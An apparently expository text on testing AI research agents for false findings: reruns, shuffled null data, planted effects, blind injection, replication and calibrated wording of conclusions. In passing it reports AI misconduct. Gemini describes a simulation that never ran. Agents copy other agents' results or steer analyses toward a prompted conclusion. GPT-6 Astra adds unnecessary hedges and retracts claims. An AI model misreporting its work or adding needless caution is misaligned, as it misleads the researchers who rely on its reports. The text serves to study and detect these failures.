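An agent can also leave the arithmetic to code. For each result, it would enter the prior, the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true and the probability if it is false, with a source for each number. A program would then calculate the posterior and save the inputs. For the glow tests, a reviewer would see "10% false positives, independent between runs" and could ask whether coloured compounds make that assumption wrong, which the code would not check. The system should also take the result from the program's own output, because a model can describe a calculation that never ran, as Gemini did with its invented simulation.

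None of this helps if the agent never updates. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that better scaffolds cannot solve this problem and that the models need different training. In their statistical analysis of what predicts success, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the choice of scaffold for only 1.5%. They also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps improved results on procedural tasks, but results on hypothesis-driven tasks improved only when agents received nearly the whole solution.

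This evidence is weaker than it looks, because neither scaffold made the agent keep a list of its beliefs or revise it after each result. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol from the previous section requires both, and the agent that used it updated its probabilities regularly. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites the 1.5% figure but also recommends a lasting record of beliefs that an agent can revise. Two of its authors also worked on the Ríos-García study, so it does not independently support that study's findings.

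In *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a record of this kind on agents that improve other agents' software. Before each change, the agent wrote down which tasks it expected to improve and why. Afterwards, it compared the prediction with the results and corrected its list of beliefs. On tasks not used during the search, the resulting software outscored that of a control agent without the list by 2 to 15 percentage points on all five benchmarks. The content of the list mattered too, since another model predicted the effects of changes better with the real list than with a copy of the same length and format that contained false conclusions.

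## Testing whether the system mistakes noise for a finding

A laboratory can test an AI research system in much the same way as an instrument, by giving it cases with known answers. A full test has five steps:

1. Rerun the analysis on the same data, to see how much the answer depends on the agent's choices.
2. Run it on null data, to count how often the system reports a finding when there is nothing to find.
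3. Plant effects of several known sizes, to see which ones it detects and how large it says they are.
4. Repeat some of the physical experiments, because every rerun shares the errors already in the data.
5. Score the system's stated probabilities against the outcomes.

### Rerunning the analysis

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 runs of agents on three questions, such as whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. For each question, every agent had to estimate the same quantity from the same data. An auditing model read the full transcripts and passed 67% of the runs. Even among those, estimates for a question about television news and political views ranged from negative to positive.

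The instructions also affected the answers. Compared with a sceptical prompt, prompts that told the agents to search for support raised the share of runs supporting the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points. Telling them only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made much less difference. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive prompt and 23% of those with a neutral one. This narrowed the gap between prompts but didn't close it. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, which newer models have since overtaken.

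A stated belief can have a larger effect when the agent tries many analyses before choosing one. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, told some agents that immigration weakens support for the welfare state and told others that it strengthens that support. Each agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds, and reported one. The two groups' results were nearly the same in the first round, then diverged. The final gap was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views on immigration.

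A careful reader would have had trouble spotting the problem. Across four such questions, 86% of the reported analyses passed an AI review for major errors, and a majority of human reviewers passed 78% of a sample. Reruns therefore give information that reviewing a single report does not.

Miao and colleagues summarise reruns with an m-value, the probability that a reasonable analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If 6 of 200 analyses do so, m is 3%. In the human immigration study, 13.5% of the reported analyses had an m-value below 5%. Gunsilius and colleagues object that the m-value depends on which analyses go into the comparison, so adding a few agents with extreme views could make an odd result look ordinary. The m-value also doesn't show whether the data contain a real effect, so it can't replace a null test.

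### What the spread consists of

Differences between reruns often come from one or two choices. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for one stock-market fund and six hypotheses about how the market had changed. The interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the estimates, was 0.43 percentage points a year for the quoted spread (the gap between buying and selling prices) and 10.69 points for trading volume.

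Nearly all of the disagreement about volume came from the choice of unit. Agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, while agents that measured it in shares found a fall of about 4.6%. Both can be right, because the price of a share rose. Among agents that used the same unit, the interquartile range was at most 0.25 points. Averaging all 150 answers would have hidden this, so a laboratory should group the reruns by their main choices before summarising them.

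After written AI peer reviews, 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, but the spread of their results stayed almost the same. Seeing the five top-rated reports cut the spread by 80% to 99% among agents that moved to the same kind of measure. Much of this convergence was imitation. For volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

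Comparing reruns requires knowing which choices the agents made, and a list written in advance will miss some of them. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) built a program that works out the list from the agents' code. They applied it to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' soccer analyses and 19 by human teams. Of the decision points the analyses reached most often, 60% had no counterpart in the original study's list. Between 7% and 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report.

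The program's list also varied across runs on identical input, from about 281 to 317 decision points, although the common ones were stable. The list is therefore useful for finding choices that matter but not for counting them.

### Agreement between copies of one model

Agreement among 50 copies of one model shows that the model is consistent, but all 50 may have made the same questionable choice. All 50 of Gao and Xiao's agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 measured market efficiency with variance ratios, while 87% of the 100 that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation. Both measures are standard in finance. A laboratory that ran only Opus would have seen no sign that another standard measure was available.

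Using models from two companies helps only partly. Gao and Xiao repeated the independent analyses with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. The Codex agents' interquartile range was 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents, so the Codex results alone would have made the answer look far more certain than the Claude results suggest.

All 150 Claude agents also fitted a straight-line trend. In an earlier study with similar hypotheses, 58% of human teams calculated relative changes instead. The wording of the instructions may have led the agents to fit a trend, which would be another kind of shared error because every agent received the same prompt.

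Instead of doing 150 reruns, researchers can more cheaply have one agent list the reasonable choices, another judge which are valid, and a program run the combinations. Gao and Xiao did this for ten published papers at a median cost of $56 per paper. Depending on the paper and result, the estimate had the published direction in 22% to 100% of the combinations, and was also statistically significant in 0% to 78%. This method covers the choices more evenly than repeated sampling, but it still misses any choice the first agent doesn't list.

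### Null data with an open-ended request

Miao and colleagues primed agents with opposing beliefs and randomly broke the link between immigration and attitudes to welfare in the data. The agents still disagreed, with a gap of 0.008 compared with 0.020 on the real data. Because the altered data contained no relationship between the two, the gap came from the agents' choices.

An open-ended request makes false findings much more likely. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked agents for one compelling finding. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time. The highest rate among the four models tested was 98%. A single test chosen in advance would produce a false positive 5% of the time. Picking the best of 15 independent tests would raise that to 54%, and the best of 41 to 88%. The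 correction described earlier, which reruns the agent on random subsamples, brought the false positive rates close to 5%.

A laboratory should run the null test with the prompts it actually uses, because a system may have a low false positive rate when someone asks whether catalyst B outperforms catalyst A, but a very high one when someone asks what is interesting about the catalysts.

### Shuffled columns and two checks

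Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, tested a GPT-5.2-Codex agent on yes-or-no questions about 11 datasets from published studies. The agent analysed each dataset and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

The researchers made null data by shuffling every column independently. If a table lists class sizes and test scores, shuffling gives each school a random class size and a random score, so any relationship between them disappears. The agent analysed each dataset 100 times in its real form and 100 times in its shuffled form. The runs also included small changes that should not affect a competent analyst, such as anonymous column names, irrelevant extra columns, or a sentence stating which answer to expect.

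Rewolinski and colleagues then applied two checks:

- The Yes check asks whether the average answer on the real data is above 50 by more than chance would explain.
- The Overlap check asks whether the answers on real data differ from those on shuffled data. It measures the area that the two distributions share, from 0 (completely separate) to 1 (identical), and a dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

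| Question | Average, shuffled | Average, real | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 27 | 94 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned players get more red cards? | 23 | 64 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30 | 70 | 0.07 | Both |
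| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes only |
| Do group size and location decide monkey contests? | 25 | 30 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simpler page layout speed up dyslexic readers? | 25 | 21 | 0.68 | Neither |
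| Does having children reduce affairs? | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's copying of others vary with culture and age? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | Neither |

Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one, on schools, gave a positive answer that the Overlap check could not separate well from noise. The schools average of 56 was slightly higher than the 53 for mortgages, but the answers varied so widely that many could have come from shuffled data. The different results for schools and mortgages depend on the threshold, and with a limit of 0.3 schools would also have passed.

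On all 11 datasets, at least one run on the real data gave a yes. Someone who ran the agent only once could therefore have gotten a yes to any of the questions, including the six that failed at least one check. For eight datasets, five to ten runs matched the full result more than 95% of the time. The soccer question took about 15 runs. The mortgage question took about 100, because its average answer was so close to 50 that smaller samples often gave the wrong result on the Yes check.

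Passing both checks does not make the answer correct, because shuffling also removes indirect relationships, such as one that exists only because schools with smaller classes have richer families. Some of the datasets are famous, so the agent's training data may have included the published answers.

### Why the agent found effects in noise

The average answer on shuffled data was no for every dataset, but some individual runs gave a clear yes. Rewolinski and colleagues found two main reasons. One was that the agent sometimes misread its own statistics. On the shuffled data about affairs, its two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which are no evidence of an effect, but it still answered 80 out of 100.

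In other runs, the agent tried several tests and based its answer on the most favourable one. On the shuffled data about children's copying, age had no significant effect, and most differences between sites were not significant either. But the smallest p-value for a site was about 0.006, and the agent answered 70. The two models it had fitted contained about 16 such p-values. If they were independent, at least one that small would occur by chance 9% of the time.

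An agent's estimate of how stable the result is does not replace these runs. A second copy of the agent reviewed each analysis, including the code, and estimated how many of 100 reruns would give a more positive answer. The correlation between these estimates and the actual shares was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70, whatever the actual share was.

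People analysing the same data also disagree. In an earlier study, 29 human teams analysed the soccer data, and three data scientists rated the teams' reports on the agent's scale. On that scale, 76% of the human analyses counted as a yes, compared with 86% of the agent's. The human answers were spread fairly evenly, while the agent's clustered around 70 and 40. The human teams never received shuffled data, so the comparison can't show whether they would report fewer false findings than the agent.

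### Choosing good null data

Shuffling every column is easy, but it destroys the relationships between explanatory variables, which may make the data easier for an agent to dismiss. Shuffling only the outcome column keeps those relationships. A laboratory can also make the test stricter by using comparison data with a real but tiny effect instead of no effect. When Rewolinski and colleagues did this with an effect that explained 1% of the variation in the outcome, the soccer and mortgage questions no longer passed.

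Shuffling a table tests only the analysis. A laboratory could also test the robot by splitting one batch of catalyst into two bottles, labeling them A and B, and having the system compare them. Any difference it reports is false. This test would reveal biases that shuffling would miss, such as the system always putting catalyst B in the edge wells.

The null test can also be wrong. When agents wrote the code for Gao and Xiao's ten papers, one agent called an invalid shuffling procedure a randomisation test. Another built a test on data that was supposed to contain no effect but still contained the real one. A reviewing agent caught both errors. Without that review, both programs would have produced believable numbers.

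### Auditing claims against random genes

A laboratory can also use null comparisons to check individual claims after a system has made them. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, did this for explanations that the AI research system Kosmos had proposed for how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They rebuilt each analysis and repeated it with thousands of randomly chosen genes or gene sets. If random genes predict the response equally well, the ones Kosmos picked have no special predictive value.

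| Claim by Kosmos | Result | Random choices that did as well | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Activity of five DNA-damage genes predicts the response of p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage | correlation −0.40 | 75.6% | Refuted |
| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation represses one group of genes | correlation 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | correlation 0.70 | 0.39% | Supported |
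| Activity of 12 genes predicts relapse in prostate cancer | concordance 0.613 | 1.7% | Ambiguous |

"Refuted" is too strong for the claim about p53, because the data covered only four cell types. Of the 24 ways to rank four items, 18 give a correlation of at least 0.40 in either direction, and even a perfect correlation would arise by chance one time in 12. These data could hardly have supported the claim, so the lack of support is only weak evidence against it.

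The evidence for CDO1 also depends on how Kosmos chose the gene. Of 10,000 random genes, 39 had a correlation at least as strong as CDO1's. If Kosmos had searched the same data for a strong correlation, it would have found a gene that passed this test even if no gene had a real effect. Nusrat and Nusrat note that Kosmos also drew on the literature, which makes the result more plausible. They tested the claim on the data Kosmos had already used, so it still needs confirmation on new data.

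The relapse result is harder to interpret. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher risk score relapsed sooner, and guessing gives 0.5. Few random sets of 12 genes matched the original set's concordance of 0.613. But 37% of the random sets had an equally large hazard ratio, which measures how much the relapse rate rises with the score. The audit's abstract says the 12 genes do not capture a prognostic signal, while its results section describes a real but unremarkable one. Concordance is probably the fairer comparison, because the size of a hazard ratio depends on how widely the scores vary between patients.

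The audit recommends stating each claim so that it could be shown to be false, choosing a test that addresses it directly, working out what chance alone would produce, and deciding how strong a result must be to support the claim. Recalculating is slower than reading the system's records, but it can catch more errors. When Queen and colleagues changed an error rate in a Kosmos report from 43% to 34%, only five of nine AI auditors noticed.

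### Planting effects of known size

A system that never reported anything would pass every null test, so a laboratory also needs to know which real effects the system misses. Rewolinski and colleagues replaced the outcome in each dataset with a prediction from the other columns plus random noise, and adjusted the noise so that the planted signal explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variation. With no signal, all 11 datasets failed both checks. The agent's answers generally became more positive as the signal grew, but they became more negative for two questions about the direction of an effect, because the planted effect was in the opposite direction.

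*LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a study of how language models answer when they play different personas, keeps more of the real data's structure. It rebuilds each answer from group averages and adds back the remainder with a random sign. This removes any special effect of a combination of traits but keeps noise of a realistic size. The benchmark then shifts the answers for a few chosen combinations by a known amount. Some datasets get no shift, so anything a method flags in them is a false positive.

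Testing with only one effect size can be misleading, so several are needed. Suppose an agent compares the yields of two catalysts, with ten runs each and a scatter of 2 percentage points between runs. To test the agent, the laboratory takes runs of a single catalyst, splits them at random into two groups, and adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 points to one group. The table compares how often a hypothetical agent reports a difference with how often a t-test would at a 5% threshold.

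| Planted difference | Agent reports a difference | t-test reports a difference |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 points | 40% | 5% |
| 1 point | 46% | 19% |
| 2 points | 70% | 56% |
| 3 points | 92% | 89% |

The agent reports a difference 40% of the time when there is none, and planting a difference of 1 point barely changes that rate. If the laboratory had planted only differences of 3 points, the agent would have seemed slightly better than the t-test. The laboratory should also compare the reported sizes with the planted ones. With ten runs each, a difference has to be about 1.9 points to be significant, so when the t-test detects a planted difference of 1 point, it will usually report nearly twice the true size.

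### Blind injection

Gravitational-wave astronomers developed a demanding version of this test. The LIGO and Virgo detectors measure tiny changes in the distances between mirrors. During some observing periods, a small team could secretly push the mirrors to imitate a passing wave. Everyone else knew this might happen, but not whether or when it would.

In September 2010, the detectors recorded what looked like the collision of two dense stars or black holes. The researchers analysed the signal for about six months and drafted a paper announcing it. In March 2011 they opened a sealed envelope and learned that the team had planted it. The researchers had also noticed a signal injected in 2007, but did not think the evidence was strong enough to claim a detection.

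These searches also use better null data than shuffling would provide. The researchers shift one detector's recording by several seconds relative to another's, so a real wave can no longer appear in both at the right moment. Each recording keeps its natural noise, including the sudden glitches that most resemble a signal.

A laboratory can copy several features of blind injection when it tests an AI research system:

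- Plant the effect as early as possible. Adding a known amount of by-product to a vial tests the pump, the chromatograph and the analysis, while editing a results table tests only the analysis.
- Vary the number of planted effects and sometimes plant none, so that the system can't assume that there is something to find.
- Keep the list of planted effects where the agents cannot read it. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents that were not isolated from each other found and copied other agents' results.
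- Reveal the answer only after the system has committed to a written conclusion and a probability.

A self-driving laboratory also has to remove the planted results before it chooses more experiments, or it may spend the next week trying to improve an ineffective catalyst.

### Adversarial experiments

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose that agents should focus on trying to refute claims. When an agent writes software, each failed test rules out a wrong program, but more analysis of a fixed dataset mostly adds further explanations that fit. They therefore want every claim from an agent's data analysis to come with the best attempt to refute it. Reviewers would also use agents to attack the claim, which would remain a hypothesis until an experiment confirmed it.

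Two agents' analyses of an American health survey demonstrate the problem. One agent was told to find a link between vitamin D and fewer symptoms of depression, and the other was told to find none. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. They reported their results in different units, so the table converts both to the change in a depression score for every additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood.

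| Agent's instructions | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

The two results conflict less than they appear to. The second interval is more than twice as wide as the first and includes the first agent's estimate. If the true effect were −0.045, the second analysis would detect it only about a third of the time. So the agent that looked for no link found an analysis that was unlikely to detect an effect of that size, which doesn't refute the claim.

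An agent told to break a claim can make a test fail by choosing an imprecise analysis, which is a weakness in the proposal. Before counting a failed test against a claim, the laboratory can plant effects of the claimed size and see how often the attacking analysis finds them. If the analysis finds 90% of the planted effects but nothing in the real data, the failed test counts against the claim.

An attack that uses the same data also cannot expose an error in the data. Fa and Culjak point out that POPPER, the system that tests hypotheses with e-values, works only on existing databases. They expect agents with access to automated laboratories to eventually overcome this limitation by running experiments designed to distinguish between competing explanations.

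### Repeating the physical experiment

Most laboratories can't repeat every experiment, so they should repeat a random sample of the system's findings. If people pick the findings they like best, the success rate will be a poor estimate of how the others would do. Laboratories should also retest some candidates the system rejected, to find out what it misses. Another person or robot should prepare the materials again under coded labels, so nobody knows which result to expect.

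Real effects sometimes fail to replicate. Suppose the repeats would reproduce a real effect 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. If 15 of 20 findings replicate, the formula for correcting a classifier's count estimates the share of real effects as (0.75 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 93%, with a standard uncertainty of 13 percentage points because there are only 20 repeats. The five failures therefore don't justify concluding that a quarter of the findings were false, unless the repeats were precise enough to detect nearly every real effect.

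### How many tests are enough

A system with a false positive rate of 14% would produce no false findings in 20 null runs about 5% of the time. Twenty runs without a false finding therefore put the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate at about 14%, the value of p for which (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05. Even one false finding would raise this limit considerably.

| Null runs | 95% upper limit with no false findings | 95% upper limit with one |
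|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

These limits assume that the runs are independent and resemble the system's real work. Running the agent 300 times on one shuffled table gives a precise rate for that table, but the rate may be very different for another. It is better to spread the runs over many datasets. A system that screens thousands of compounds needs a much lower rate than 20 runs can establish.

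Twenty cases are also too few to distinguish an accuracy of 80% from one of 90%. A system that is right 80% of the time would get at least 18 right in 21% of tests, and one that is right 90% of the time would get 16 or fewer right in 13% of them. About 110 cases would usually be enough to show that a system with 90% accuracy is more than 80% accurate. Comparing two systems with these accuracies on separate cases would take about 200 cases per system.

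The same limits apply to stated probabilities. If a system gives 20 claims a probability of 90% and 17 turn out to be true, the result is consistent with both good calibration and a true rate of 80%. Null runs, planted effects and repeated experiments provide outcomes for the Brier score. The test cases should contain real effects in realistic proportions, or the laboratory must correct for the different base rate. The laboratory should also repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the equipment.

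## Wording the conclusion to match the evidence

Kosmos, Edison Scientific's AI research system, writes several reports at the end of each run. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) asked expert scientists to judge 102 statements from three of these reports.

| Type of statement | What the experts did | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---:|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis with their own code | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
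| Literature | Looked for published support | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Synthesis | Decided whether the conclusion followed from the reported results | 57.9% (11 of 19) |

The paper gives only the percentages, but no other counts fit them. The sample is small, so a result of 11 in 19 is consistent with a true rate from about 34% to 80%, and statements from the same report can share errors. When an unclear statement left experts unsure, the team clarified it and asked again, which ordinary readers cannot do.

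When the experts evaluated the synthesis statements, they assumed that the reported results were correct and still rejected 8 of the 19. They did not see the code and papers that Kosmos links to its statements, but the links would not have changed these rejections. Links help readers check a calculation, and these errors were in how Kosmos interpreted the results. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to make excessively strong claims.

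### Amounts and rates

In one run, Kosmos analysed small molecules in the brains of mice that had entered a cold, torpor-like state. Several nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, had become more abundant, while some of their raw materials had become scarcer. Cells can recycle nucleotides or make them from scratch. Kosmos and the human researchers both concluded that recycling had increased, but Kosmos also ruled out an increase in production from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle this, because they showed amounts at one moment rather than rates.

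Suppose a cell makes 10 units of a nucleotide a minute and uses up 10% of its stock a minute. The stock settles at 100 units. A stock of 150 could mean that the cell now makes 15 units a minute, or that it now uses up only 6.7% of its stock a minute. Cold slows most enzymes, so slower use is a serious possibility. The data support "the cold mice had more of these nucleotides", but a claim about production would need measurements over time, for example after giving the mice a labelled raw material.

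### Claims wider than the study

AI-written papers can contain correct numbers and still claim too much. In *ScientistCrew*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) had two people check five papers, two from their own multi-agent system and three from a single agent. The numbers were almost always right, but some sentences described a wider class of methods than the study had tested, such as "linear classifiers" when it had tested only logistic regression. The system's auditor had passed some of these sentences because each was linked to a claim that the data supported. When the researchers also listed what each study had not tested, the auditor caught four of the five overreaching sentences, compared with three before. One extra sentence is weak evidence of an improvement, but the list takes little effort to write.

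Missing evidence calls for different wording from contrary evidence. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked 171 claims about experimental results from three AI research systems. Six conflicted with the records, and another 52 could not be verified from them. In a test of the paper's own system, an AI memory design raised a score for answer quality from 0.306 to 0.391. Tests that removed one component at a time were missing for some components, so the result supports a claim about the whole design but not about which part helped.

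### Summaries that generalise

A careful conclusion can become broader when a language model summarises it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it left out a quantity ("children like sweets"), changed a result from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. One trial found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

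Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20% had a broad conclusion. The table shows the share of summaries that had one, both with a simple prompt and with a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The accuracy prompt made three of these four models worse. But the measure is strict, since changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as broadening a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the broader claims were justified.

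They also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries by medical experts. The paper's abstract describes the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to generalise, but the figure, 4.85, is an odds ratio. If 40% of the expert summaries had broad conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76% of the models' summaries did, making them less than twice as likely to generalise.

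*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a related problem, whether rewriting changes how certain a finding sounds. These are the results for three of the larger models when they rewrote single findings as news.

| Model | Sounded more certain | Sounded less certain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

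Most of the smaller models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. In radiology reports, the changes also accumulated with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The same could happen in a research system that repeatedly condenses its own notes.

When five models were told to preserve the meaning and certainty of news text and add nothing unsupported, the average share of rewrites that changed the certainty fell from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the average looked unbiased even though many sentences were still wrong. A system should therefore compare each rewritten claim with the original.

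### Hypotheses of no effect

AI-written reports may leave out "no effect" as a possible explanation because the model never proposed it. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, gave 26 models the background and research question from published preprints and asked for hypotheses. The researchers who wrote the preprints had predicted no effect in about 0.8% of cases, while nearly all the models did so in fewer than 0.4%.

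Models predicted no effect less often than people, but people rarely did so either. Software counted these predictions, although the title suggests that the 6,749 participating scientists did. The scientists rated hypotheses for qualities such as novelty and plausibility. The preprints' authors also had an advantage, because they could draw on preliminary results that the models had not seen.

A laboratory can require "no effect" as one of the hypotheses. It also has to word negative results carefully. Bao and colleagues cite a study of psychology abstracts in which only 18% of 137 negative statements correctly reported a result as non-significant. Others claimed there was no difference. The remedy, as for a chemical below the detection limit, is to report how large an effect the data still allow.

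### Numbers, words and grades

A numerical probability is the most precise way to state confidence, and later calculations can use it directly, but it can look more exact than it is. In the diffraction example, the probability that the powder was the target compound was 69%, with a range of 46% to 84% depending on how often the list of candidates was incomplete. The conclusion should include that range along with the 69%.

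The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90%, and "virtually certain" for at least 99%. On this scale, the powder would be "likely" to be the target before the composition test and "very likely" afterwards, when the probability rose to 92%. These words are easy to read but less precise than numbers, since 69% and 89% are both "likely". The IPCC also has a separate scale of confidence, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. Authors can use this scale when they have no good basis for a probability.

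In medicine, the GRADE system rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts high and evidence from observational studies usually starts low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or likely publication bias, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. Readers learn why the evidence is weak, which they could not learn from "60%" alone. But a GRADE rating is not a probability, so software cannot use it in Bayes' rule.

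Readers often misunderstand words for probability even when they are officially defined. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues found that people took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word helped. People also disagree about how certain ordinary scientific prose sounds. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two versions of a finding sounded more certain, agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

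A good default is to report a word and a number together, such as "likely (69%, range 46% to 84%)", and to use a grade with reasons when nobody can defend a number.

### Rewriting one sentence

The mouse experiment also provides an overclaimed sentence to repair. Kosmos compared the share of one type of membrane lipid that contained polyunsaturated fatty acids, which help to keep membranes fluid in the cold. The average was 31.0% in six cold mice and 30.0% in five mice that had received the same brain stimulation but stayed warm. It was 30.6% in the control mice. Kosmos presented this as a way of adapting to cold that could help preserve membrane function, and the expert rejected the interpretation. In simpler words, the claim was:

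"Cold mice remodel their brain lipids to protect their membranes."

1. Add the effect size and its interval. The difference is 1.0 percentage point. If the published ± figures are standard deviations, the 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 2.1 points. A t-test that assumes equal scatter gives 0.1 to 2.0, which is just significant, but the warm mice varied more than twice as much as the cold ones.
2. State the conditions tested. The result comes from brain tissue in one experiment with 11 mice, and nobody measured how well the membranes worked.
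3. Name the rivals not excluded. The control mice were closer to the cold mice than to the warm ones, so the warm housing may have lowered the share in the warm mice.
4. Give the number of hypotheses tried. Suppose the log shows 40 lipid comparisons. With no real effects, about two would still be significant at the 5% level.
5. Say what would overturn the claim. If lipid shares vary by about 0.7 points between mice, a repeat with 12 cold and 12 control mice would usually rule out a 1-point rise if cooling had no effect.

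The rewritten conclusion could be:

"In one experiment, the polyunsaturated share of a membrane lipid was 1.0 percentage point higher in six cold mice than in five warm ones (95% interval −0.1 to 2.1). This was one of 40 lipid comparisons, and warm housing could explain the difference. We will drop the idea that cooling raises this share if a repeat with 12 cold and 12 control mice rules out a rise of 1 point."

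This wording is too long for an abstract, where researchers could write "We found weak evidence that cooling changes brain lipids." The claim record can hold the full version.

### Too much caution

Adding "may" to every sentence hides which claims are weak. Suppose a report makes 20 claims, ten with a 95% chance of being true and ten with a 30% chance. If all 20 say "may", a reader who trusts them all will accept about seven false claims from the weak group, while a reader who ignores them all will discard nine or ten true claims from the strong group. Wording the two groups differently would let the reader use the strong claims and test the weak ones.

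Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, found that recent OpenAI models add many unnecessary qualifications. They asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review. For every 100 words in paragraphs about results, GPT-6 Astra added 1.3 qualifications that had no basis in the text it received, compared with 0.04 in the authors' originals. It also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims, while no other model retracted more than 1%.

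Two PhD students then checked a sample of changes against the full papers. The changes came from a prompt that asked the models to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Of 60 added qualifications, mostly by GPT-6 Astra, both students called 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. Retractions were warranted more often. Of the 18 that both students identified, they agreed that 13 were warranted and one was unnecessary. They also found unnecessary changes elsewhere in the sample, including one in which GPT-6 Astra dropped a finding that summaries in the journal eLife simplify the research more, although the paper's readability scores supported it. So the claims the model retracted were often worth checking, but the qualifications it added mostly made the text longer.

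Whether the models added unsupported qualifications depended heavily on the request. None did when Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing. This helps explain why Belem and colleagues, who asked for paraphrases and news stories instead of text that could survive criticism, found that many models make claims sound more certain.

AI reviewers may encourage defensive hedging. They scored the more defensive versions higher, and deleting only the qualifications lowered the overall score by 0.8 points out of 10. Four human readers found GPT-6 Astra's defensive versions harder to read. A laboratory that chooses its wording by an AI reviewer's score could therefore add hedges without matching its conclusions to the evidence any better.

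The right number of hedges depends on the subject, so counting them is not a good way to judge a conclusion's wording. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found fewer hedges in a mathematical journal than in most others, possibly because proofs do not need them. A better rule is to keep a qualification only if it names a specific limit, such as a wide interval, an untested condition or a rival explanation that has not been ruled out. This rule would cut "These results may not generalise", which could end any paper, and keep "we tested only mice, 30 minutes after brain stimulation", which shows the reader which experiment to do next.
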